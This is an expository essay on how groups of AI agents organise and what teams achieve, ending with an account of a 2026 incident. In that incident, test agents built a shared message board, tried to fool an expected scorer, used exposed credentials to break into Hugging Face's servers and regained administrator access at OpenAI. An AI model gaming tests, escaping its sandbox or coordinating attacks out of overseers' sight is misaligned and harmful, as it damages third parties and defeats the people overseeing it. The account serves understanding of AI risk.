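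In a federation, each group of agents has a delegate that handles its dealings with outsiders. If 1,200 agents form 40 groups of 30 and the delegates all talk to one another, the federation needs 1,940 links. This is somewhat more than a tree needs, but no single agent is at the top. A delegate can also translate for its members, which helps when agents from different makers have no common language. If too many requests arrive, though, the delegate becomes a bottleneck for its group.

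Many working systems combine several forms of organisation. Horling and colleagues built a sensor network in which one kind of manager searched each area for new vehicles and another kind followed each vehicle already found. A sensor could receive requests from three or more managers, so it gave following a known vehicle priority over searching for new ones. Language models have made it easier to compare forms of organisation. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (Zhuge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test in which a "monarchy" of models answered questions about pictures better than a "democracy", perhaps because the voters were image models with a poor grasp of language.

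*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that companies exist, even though prices can coordinate people who have no boss, because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange, often without knowing in advance exactly what the work will involve. An employment contract deals with this uncertainty by limiting what the employer may ask and leaving the details for later. Within a firm, a worker moves to another department because a manager orders it, and prices play no direct part.

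Coase used the same reasoning to explain why one giant firm does not run the whole economy. A firm tends to grow until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying out that transaction on the open market. As it grows, its managers have more to organise and make worse use of its resources, which economists call diminishing returns to management.

AI agents could reduce both the cost of coordinating work inside a firm and the cost of buying it from outsiders. Larger hierarchies become practical if a coordinator can direct thousands of agents, but outside contracts also become cheaper if agents can negotiate them in a second. Coase made a similar point about the telephone, which helps managers reach distant offices and traders find one another. He concluded that an invention's effect on the size of firms depends on which cost it reduces more.

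### What delegation loses

Instructions can lose some of their meaning at each layer. If each layer preserves 95 per cent of what the layer above intended, four layers preserve about 81 per cent (0.95⁴). The economist Oliver Williamson modelled such losses in 1967 to explain why firms stop growing. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) extends his model so that the quality of communication can change over time. Its conjecture is that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable and cannot recover, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a simulation.

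Multiplying percentages is accurate only if nobody corrects mistakes, but a subordinate can ask what an instruction meant, and a coordinator can forward the original request with its own. The percentages also give every part of an instruction equal weight. If a person asks for a tidy customer database with nothing deleted, and a coordinator shortens this to "tidy the database", the condition that protected the data is lost.

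A flatter tree has fewer layers in which meaning can be lost, but it puts more work on each coordinator. If each report takes one minute to read, a coordinator with ten subordinates needs ten minutes to read them all, and one with 1,199 needs about 20 hours. Subordinates can send shorter reports, but they might leave out something the coordinator needs. In experiments on large sensor networks by Yadgar and colleagues, cited by Horling and Lesser, shorter hierarchies tracked objects more accurately because the data was merged fewer times, while taller ones greatly reduced the computing load on each agent.

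Hierarchies are also vulnerable to the loss of a few members. In a tree with a span of ten, removing the top agent leaves ten branches with no link between them, and removing an agent just below the top cuts off about a tenth of the group. Another agent can take the lost agent's place, but it may lack the information its predecessor had gathered. The branches may keep working, so an attack on the leader of a group of agents might leave several smaller groups. Simon observed that when Alexander the Great died, his empire similarly broke up into some of the large units from which he had assembled it. A contract net is harder to break up because any member can become a manager.

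Subordinates may also have aims of their own, a difficulty economists call the principal-agent problem. The flat agent on the Lisbon trip might belong to a letting company and put the flats with the highest commission first. The coordinator receives only the list, so it would have to repeat the search to discover the bias.

Spot checks take less work than checking everything, but they are effective only if subordinates cannot predict them. The economists Calvo and Wellisz showed in a model of supervision that loss of control can limit a firm's size if employees know when they are being monitored, but that the height of the hierarchy imposes no limit if they cannot tell. By the same logic, a large hierarchy of AI agents would be harder to supervise if its members could recognise a check and behave well only while it lasted.

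### When the members are software

A firm has to find, train and pay human employees, whereas software agents cost little to copy. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company that copies its best engineer as often as it likes, or copies a whole team that already works well together. Owners therefore have a clear incentive to replace employees with agents. *The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the view in its title to Daniel Miessler, a security specialist. Agents need no wages, but somebody has to pay for the computers that run them. Patel expects the chief executive's role to cost the most, because better decisions there are worth enough to justify a great deal of computing.

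Copying also eases some weaknesses of hierarchies. An overloaded coordinator can clone itself and give the clone part of its work, a technique that computer scientists were studying in the 1990s. If the coordinator fails, a recently saved copy can replace it without losing much of what it knew. A coordinator can also give a subordinate its whole memory, including the reasons for its instructions, instead of writing a brief. Patel suggests that copies of one chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers at Google, and that a central AI could then absorb what each copy had learned.

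A coordinator may receive more memories than it can use. If 1,199 subordinates each handed back 10,000 words, it would have about 12 million words to process. Horling and Lesser warn that extra information helps an agent only if it has enough computing power to analyse it, and can otherwise distract it. Patel concedes in a footnote that having to compress a message may be useful, because the sender must work out what matters. He gives only a 25 per cent chance that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

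Patel's most doubtful claim is that copying removes the principal-agent problem inside the firm. Copies can still have conflicting tasks, as when one negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller. Even if the copies all want the same thing, it may not be what the owners want. Patel sees this danger too, and expects a worse conflict between AI managers who know everything about the company and shareholders who know almost nothing. A firm of copies would be an especially unified group agent, a collective that can usefully be described as having beliefs and goals of its own. In a firm of people, an employee who objects to an order can refuse it, resign or tell the press, but if one copy sees nothing wrong with an order, the others probably won't either.

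## What present-day agent teams can do that single agents cannot

The argument for fearing a society of AI agents depends on an organised group being able to do what none of its members can do alone. Researchers have tested this with agents built on language models and found that working as a team nearly doubles the score on some tasks and cuts it by more than half on others. The largest group with a published account, about 10,000 agents, solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

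### A coordinator and its subagents

AI companies often build teams as small hierarchies. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes one that answers research questions for users of Claude. One test was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team handles such a question in five steps.

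1. The coordinator works out a plan and saves it. The model can hold only about 200,000 tokens at a time (a token is a piece of text, usually a bit shorter than a word), so without a saved copy it could lose the plan partway through.

2. The coordinator starts several subagents, typically three to five. It gives each one an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. For the board members, each subagent could take a share of the companies.

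3. The subagents search the web at the same time. After each result, a subagent judges what it has found, looks for gaps and adjusts its next search. It then sends back its findings in condensed form.

4. The coordinator combines the findings and decides whether they are enough. If not, it starts more subagents.

5. A separate agent goes through the finished report and matches its claims to their sources.

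The team found the right names for the question about board members, while a single agent, which searched slowly, one step at a time, did not. Across Anthropic's whole internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as coordinator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone.

Much of this gain probably came from using more tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The 90 per cent gain therefore doesn't show that a team beats one agent using the same number of tokens. One agent would have struggled to use that many, though, because it can hold only 200,000 in its context.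 Five subagents can hold a million between them, and the coordinator reads only their summaries. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent.

The design needed a lot of tuning. Early coordinators sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. When a coordinator asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage" without further detail, one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic's engineers then wrote rules of thumb into the coordinator's instructions, such as one agent for a simple fact and two to four for a comparison. The coordinator still had to wait for all its subagents to finish before it continued, so one slow search could delay the whole team, and it couldn't redirect a subagent that had gone off course.

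Anthropic advised against teams for jobs whose parts depend heavily on one another, and in mid-2025 it put most programming in that category.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

A fairer test gives the team and the single agent the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They held the instructions, tools and total token budget (4,800 per attempt on average) constant and ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Some teams had a coordinator, some consisted of equals that debated until they agreed, and some mixed the two. In "independent" teams, the agents had no contact, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them.

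The table gives average success rates for a single agent and for two of the team arrangements.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information across websites | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

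Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. Results ranged from 81 per cent better to 70 per cent worse, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Teams of equals had the best results on websites (35 per cent) and office tasks (66 per cent), but their lead over a single agent was small.

Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are separate. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. The coordinator needs only their conclusions. A single agent has to do these tasks one at a time, and in the transcripts it ran out of budget before it looked widely enough.

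The Minecraft tasks are short chains in which each step depends on the one before. One agent can make a stone wall in three moves, by looking up the recipe, putting six blocks on a grid and crafting the wall. Kim and colleagues found coordinators assigning the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its tokens on messages about the job.

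The study also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45 per cent of the tasks in a test. Beyond that point, a team has fewer failures left to correct, but its messages use as much computation as before. The threshold is only a rough guide. Teams of equals did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, even though the single agent already solved 63 per cent of them, and the full statistical model accounts for little more than a third of the variation in results. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would pass 45 per cent on many of these tests. If the threshold holds, teams will be worthwhile only on increasingly hard tasks as models improve.

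Bigger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. With n agents, the number of turns (steps in which an agent reasons and responds) grew roughly as

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

This gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten, so a team just over three times as large needs more than six times as many turns. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too little budget left to reason well. That is unsurprising, since four agents sharing 4,800 tokens have enough for only about 900 words each. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a somewhat higher optimum for teams building web applications, with tokens per agent lowest at about eight agents and rising again in larger teams. This doesn't measure the quality of the work, so a larger team might still be worth the extra tokens.

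### How errors spread in a team

In the study by Kim and colleagues, independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks, compared with 53 per cent for single agents and 54 per cent for teams with a coordinator. Independent teams were therefore about 1.2 times as likely to fail as single agents. The study also reports that independent teams multiply errors by 17.2 and teams with a coordinator by 4.4. The researchers estimated these factors from transcripts to measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the chance of failing a task.

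A coordinator helps because it compares what the subagents send back. In 16 to 25 per cent of cases, single agents overlooked something they had already established, and a coordinator reduced this to 8 per cent. But working together also creates errors that a lone agent cannot make, such as misreading another agent's message or taking on a task that another already has. These occurred in 2 per cent of cases with a simple coordinator and in 12 per cent when the agents also talked among themselves, probably because the rules for who should talk to whom were too complicated.

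Kim and colleagues based their analysis on a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, which sorts 14 ways that agent teams fail into three groups. Failures of specification come from unclear tasks or roles, as with the semiconductor shortage. Misalignment occurs when agents work against each other or lack information that a colleague has, for example when two agents change the same program based on different assumptions. Failures of verification occur when a team doesn't check its result properly, for example when it delivers a program that nobody has run. Better instructions can reduce the first two kinds. Whether it is worth adding agents depends on verification, because a group that can't recognise a right answer gains little from having more members look for one.

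### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose an agent solves a hard problem with probability p, and k agents try it independently. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p, the probability that one agent succeeds, is 0.001, a single agent will almost certainly fail. The probability that at least one agent succeeds is 0.095 with a hundred agents, 0.63 with a thousand and 0.99995 with 10,000. It rises even though the individual agents are no more capable and don't need to communicate.

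The group still has to find a right answer among its attempts. With 10,000 attempts, it will have about 10 right answers and 9,990 wrong ones. If it picks one at random, its chance of being right is still 0.001, so it needs a very accurate verifier. A verifier that accepted every right answer and rejected 99 per cent of wrong ones would accept about 100 wrong answers along with the 10 right ones, so only one in eleven accepted answers would be right. If it accepted only one in a million wrong answers, almost every accepted answer would be right.

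Voting can replace a verifier only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. The 10 right answers would win a vote if the 9,990 wrong ones were all different. But if 11 agents make the same mistake, as can easily happen among copies of one model, their answer wins.

Such correlated errors limit even a group with a perfect verifier. Suppose that every copy of a model fails on the same half of all problems, perhaps because those problems need an idea that the model never produces, and that each copy solves any of the other problems with probability 0.001. Then the group's success rate can't exceed 0.5, however many copies it has. A trial with few copies wouldn't reveal this limit. The average p over all problems is 0.0005, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.049 for 100 copies, close to the true rate of 0.048. For 10,000 copies, the formula predicts 0.993, but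 the true rate is 0.50. A developer who extrapolated from small groups would therefore expect almost twice as many successes as a large group would achieve.

The obvious way to raise the ceiling is to make the agents less alike, either by using different models or by telling copies of one model to try different approaches. The evidence for mixing models is weak so far. In a preliminary test on the website task, Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams without a coordinator scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. Replacing a good agent with a worse one sacrifices a lot of ability for variety, but mixing models of similar ability might work better.

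Agents gain much more if they can share partial results. If a proof has five steps and an agent gets each one right with probability 0.1, a complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. When 500 agents each attempt the whole proof, the chance that any of them succeeds is only 0.5 per cent. But if a verifier can check each step separately, and the group makes 100 attempts at each, the chance of getting all five steps is 99.99 per cent. The total is still 500 attempts, and each is shorter. Simon's burglar has the same advantage when every dial of the safe clicks at its correct setting. Unconnected agents can't use this advantage, because somebody has to divide up the problem and pass on the steps that work.

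Mathematics has an excellent verifier in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Reading that much code in the evenings would take a person more than a lifetime, but independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof checkers by the following day. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

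### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for a solution.

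OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents settled the problem. On 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, OpenAI set agents running on an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others in their group. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the fluid's flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, so that at least some agents would be trying to prove a true statement.

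The agents also received easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 of them settled a version of the question for fluids without viscosity, or internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result to start from. It encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, and later used its coding agent, Codex, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents proved that the fluid can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

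OpenAI reports that the work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. If the group of 10,000 agents accounted for nearly all of this, each agent used about 13 million tokens and sent roughly 270 messages, or about three an hour, so it spent most of its effort on its own reasoning. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, an entire team shared 4,800 tokens. The limit of three or four agents they found follows from these small budgets, so it is no reassurance about a group whose owner will pay for millions of tokens per agent.

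If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century. Together, the agents were certainly faster than a single agent. We don't know whether one agent could have found the proof in a century, because OpenAI did not report running a single agent, or 10,000 unconnected ones, on the same problem. Sharing ideas seems to have mattered, since the group that succeeded had received ideas from other groups.

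The agents also had a lot of help. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents to the most promising one and replaced the model with a better version during the run. The basic strategy also came from people. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They had shown how to build a breakdown out of infinitely many layers, each a smooth solution, but the outside force stopped being smooth when they combined the layers. The remaining task was to keep it smooth.

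Other results of 2026 needed far fewer agents. In October OpenAI published 372 sets of results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The company said that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it made substantial progress on roughly one in eleven. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's, as Williams notes. The two had earlier used several companies' AI models for related work. A better model or expert guidance can therefore sometimes produce results of this kind without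 a group of 10,000 agents.

Alpöge and Buckmaster were also at the centre of a dispute about the September run. They had been working on closely related problems for months, and the rumours that prompted OpenAI's effort were about them. Buckmaster says they put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, which raised the possibility that OpenAI's model had learned from their unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before its release. It concedes that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly, and that the pair's result for fluids without viscosity involves an outside force, while the agents' result does not.

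TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists what would help settle the matter: which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether the company could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain. None of this was public when the article appeared. The two sides also disagree about how much people contributed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster says was untrue. Bubeck replied that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. Both may be right, since OpenAI describes people directing the search a good deal but doesn't claim that they supplied any mathematics. If the model did learn from the pair's drafts, the size of the group would explain less of its success, though the proof would be just as valid.

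### Work that gains most from size

A job gains most from thousands of agents if it splits into parts they can do separately and a quick, reliable test shows which attempts worked. Proofs often meet both conditions. Large searches for information meet the first and partly meet the second, because finding an obscure fact usually takes longer than confirming it. Long-range planning meets neither well, because each year's decisions depend on the previous year's and nobody can tell for years which plan was best.

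Finding flaws in software suits agent teams especially well, because agents can search different files of a large program without waiting for each other. Each flaw they find is useful on its own, unlike a single step of a proof. Agents can also check their findings by running code. An agent that suspects a flaw would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine can write a program that exploits it, run it on a test machine and see whether it gets control. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an OpenAI project in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws of this type in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and drafted repairs for them.

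The same properties help an attacker. Agents trying to break into a network can tell at once whether a stolen password opens an account, and can pass on the ones that do. The attacker needs only one way in, which is the case the formula describes. But unlike failed attempts at a proof, failed attempts to break into a network can alert the defenders, who may then block the rest.

For now, only rich organisations can afford such efforts. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the computing for the Navier–Stokes run cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used in total on all the problems would cost 15 million dollars at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a run that costs 5 million dollars in 2026 would cost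 about 5,000 dollars in 2031, which many criminal groups and some individuals could afford.

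## How agents meant to work alone built an organisation and attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents taking a security test at OpenAI built an organisation that nobody had planned and used it to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, the same day that Wijk and colleagues published an outside investigation of how the agents reasoned and worked together. Two of the investigation's three authors are from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third is from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

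### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks and measures how well AI models attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The test's makers estimate that the specified flaw is useless to an attacker in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, which makes those tasks impossible. There are 198 tasks, or 22 per cent, that OpenAI has never seen a model solve.

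From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, with each agent in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). About 95 per cent of the agents in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model customers already used, but OpenAI ran it here without its usual safeguards against hacking.

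An agent that can work for days on an impossible task is likely to start looking for a way round it. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to end up on the message board.

OpenAI's agents had found one another before. On 12 May, during training, an agent that was missing a file left a note requesting it in a shared service that agents use to install software. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. In June, agents on an earlier ExploitGym run took control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it without the old messages and resumed testing three days later.

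The July agents therefore could not read the old messages. But OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board existed, and the training sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate.

### From a request for help to an attack

All the agents installed software through the same rebuilt service, where they could see traces of one another's activity. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and wrote a short plea for ideas into the name of a folder that others could see. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. The plea gave almost no context, but other agents understood it, perhaps because they ran on the same model and had similar tasks. This started a message board. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one agent wrote in its reasoning. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The board grew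 much faster than another that some agents had started about five hours earlier.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the right flag for every task, and they would have passed if they had submitted these flags. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI was not using such a check. An agent could not discover this by trying, because its run ended when it submitted an answer. Hundreds of agents drew the same wrong conclusion from the same paper, which is an example of correlated errors, and they spent days trying to deal with the check they expected.

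Most of this effort went into finding a general way to make the imagined scorer accept their answers. The founder of the board had noticed that Hugging Face held a restricted collection of other agents' attempts at a similar test, and it asked for login details. On the morning of 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Early the next day, it obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent did the same and posted its method, and hundreds of agents dropped their projects to join in. At about 16:00 UTC, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. From there, the agents gained administrator access to several clusters of servers in under 13 hours.

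By the end, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

### How it ended and what the agents took

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process shut the agents down, because so many were unlikely to run out of budget together. The rest carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

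Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. While investigating that alert on 20 July, the company found evidence that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. They also collected keys to databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging. One agent submitted a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never went into use. Neither report mentions destroyed data. This account of the damage is OpenAI's own, because Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate the extent of the break-in.

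The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model came across keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage six days before, and used them to regain administrator access. This was stigmergy in the broad sense, because the later agents built on files the earlier ones had left behind.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They and the company agreed on a list of seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, including one question that OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover the first message boards, the later break-in at OpenAI, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The three say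 that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note otherwise.

The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text. As Platformer points out, OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail.

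On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote before acting, but these covered only about 30 per cent of the activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the author, or a likely one, for 99.

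The three investigators could not read all the transcripts, many of which run to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. It once missed a large amount of data and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and its accounts often favoured the agent it was reading about. The investigators found no sign that it lied, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. The number of messages on the board comes from simple text searches and is fairly dependable, but findings about motives and teamwork depend on the model's reading and deserve more caution.

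### Who gave the orders

About ten hours after the board started, a new agent arrived with the same impossible task as the founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the new agent "can take over research" and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent thanked the founder and skipped the checks it had already made.

The successor then became the board's most important coordinator. It wrote, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts", and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Its share was closer to 20 per cent on 9 July and fell to about 5 per cent by 11 July as other coordinators became more active.

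Agents that accepted the successor's assignments often passed parts of them on. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that began with the successor. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 48 per cent. Even 17 per cent would be a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200, but it was far from complete control, since other agents sent about nine in ten of the assignments.

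Few of the messages on the board gave orders, either. The investigators sorted about 70,000 messages, excluding files, by content. About 53 per cent shared information or ideas, 27 per cent were questions or requests, and only 5 per cent were explicit coordination, such as assigning a task or telling others to wait. The sorting relied mostly on the first word of each message, so it would have missed an order inside an answer.

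No agent could dismiss another or cut its budget, so a coordinator had to make requests that other agents found worthwhile. Agents offered their help on the board and stated how much budget they had left, which made it more like Smith's contract net than a company. But the board lacked the contract net's orderly comparison of bids, which may be why agents so often duplicated work.

Leadership also changed with the work. JAN183411 became a leading coordinator of the Hugging Face attack after its breakthrough there. With an agent called LILY and several others, it divided the attackers into "lanes". The successor played a minor part, assigning agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test. They found none, and the successor appears to have lost interest.

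### Mailboxes, vetoes and signatures

By 9 July the board held so many messages that listing them all was slow. That evening an agent created a folder as a personal mailbox and announced it, but no other agent wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same problem and created its own mailbox, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. It told its peers how to use the mailbox, and a few minutes later it tried to write to another agent's mailbox that did not exist yet. The idea spread slowly until other agents began to copy it. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

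Two copies of one model are quite likely to solve the same problem in the same way, so inventing the mailbox twice is less remarkable than it would be for two people. The model's training data also presumably included email. The agents were adapting familiar human tools to a strange setting, which may be why they needed only days.

Agents also agreed on words for managing shared work. They used HOLD to tell others to wait and VETO to block a proposal. One team had a rule that only agent B could change an important shared file. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D looked up how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D for taking over.

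The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and wrote that the culprit must be reckless or malicious.

One veto prevented harm. An agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent, 38148c, which had found the stolen credentials, vetoed the plan because it amounted to social engineering, or manipulating people to gain access, and the first agent obeyed. The agents evidently had some sense of limits, but it was an odd one, since the same group was willing to break into the company that hosted the data.

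Any agent could post on the board under any name, so a name did not reliably show who had written a message. On 13 July one agent mixed up two names, posted as another agent and triggered an action by mistake. Agents responded by adopting digital signatures. An agent published a key, which the others could use to check that later messages came from whoever had published it. Nineteen agents published keys within about two and a half hours, and they had signed 429 messages by the end of the day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The signatures came too late to matter much to the Hugging Face attack, because its main coordinators had stopped running more than a day earlier.

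### Agents that gave up their own runs

The agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. An agent called 49903 suggested that, before submitting, an agent could leave behind a small program that would report to the board when the scoring began. The report would come too late to help the agent that left the program, and a fault in the program could make that agent fail its task.

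Several agents near the end of their budgets tried the idea on 9 July. The successor later revived it by appointing recruiters, who searched for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. A dozen or more agents offered one volunteer suggestions and code, and on 11 July the volunteer's program revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

Recruiters also looked for agents that had seen their flag in an unintended way. These agents were known on the board as "poisoned", because they expected the imagined scorer to fail them whatever they did. One of them, KAM1196A, had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget but fairness was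 in favour, and it decided to go ahead. The investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

These sacrifices had more to do with agents' estimates of their own chances than with a shared purpose like that of worker ants. After others had urged it on, an agent with a very large budget left wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational". Agents that expected to pass could be more careful. When 49903's own turn came, it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the board, and it deleted its program minutes before submitting.

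Many agents did help others at some disadvantage to themselves, though. Wijk and colleagues saw almost no free-riding, in which agents use others' work while concentrating on their own tasks. Agents also rarely traded favours explicitly. The research model's training in collaboration probably explains some of this generosity.

The experiments with the scorer are also evidence that the group could do what no member could do alone, because they needed at least two agents, one to end its run and another to read the report. This evidence is firmer than the investigators' general judgement that a single long-running agent would have missed many of the board's milestones. But it shows a need for only two agents, not 1,200.

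By 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found it difficult to tell how much the coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them. Some of it was plainly wasteful. Agents noticed that their sandboxes sometimes restarted, announced patterns based on very few cases, and persuaded others to hurry their plans before a wave of restarts that never came. One agent volunteered to trigger a restart and never returned.

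The Hugging Face attack probably went better than the effort to fool the scorer because the agents could check almost every step of the attack. They couldn't check their attempts to fool the scorer, because nobody on the board could see a score.

### Why they joined

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, on the morning of 11 July. The model recorded each agent's apparent motives, and most agents had several.

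| Motive | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
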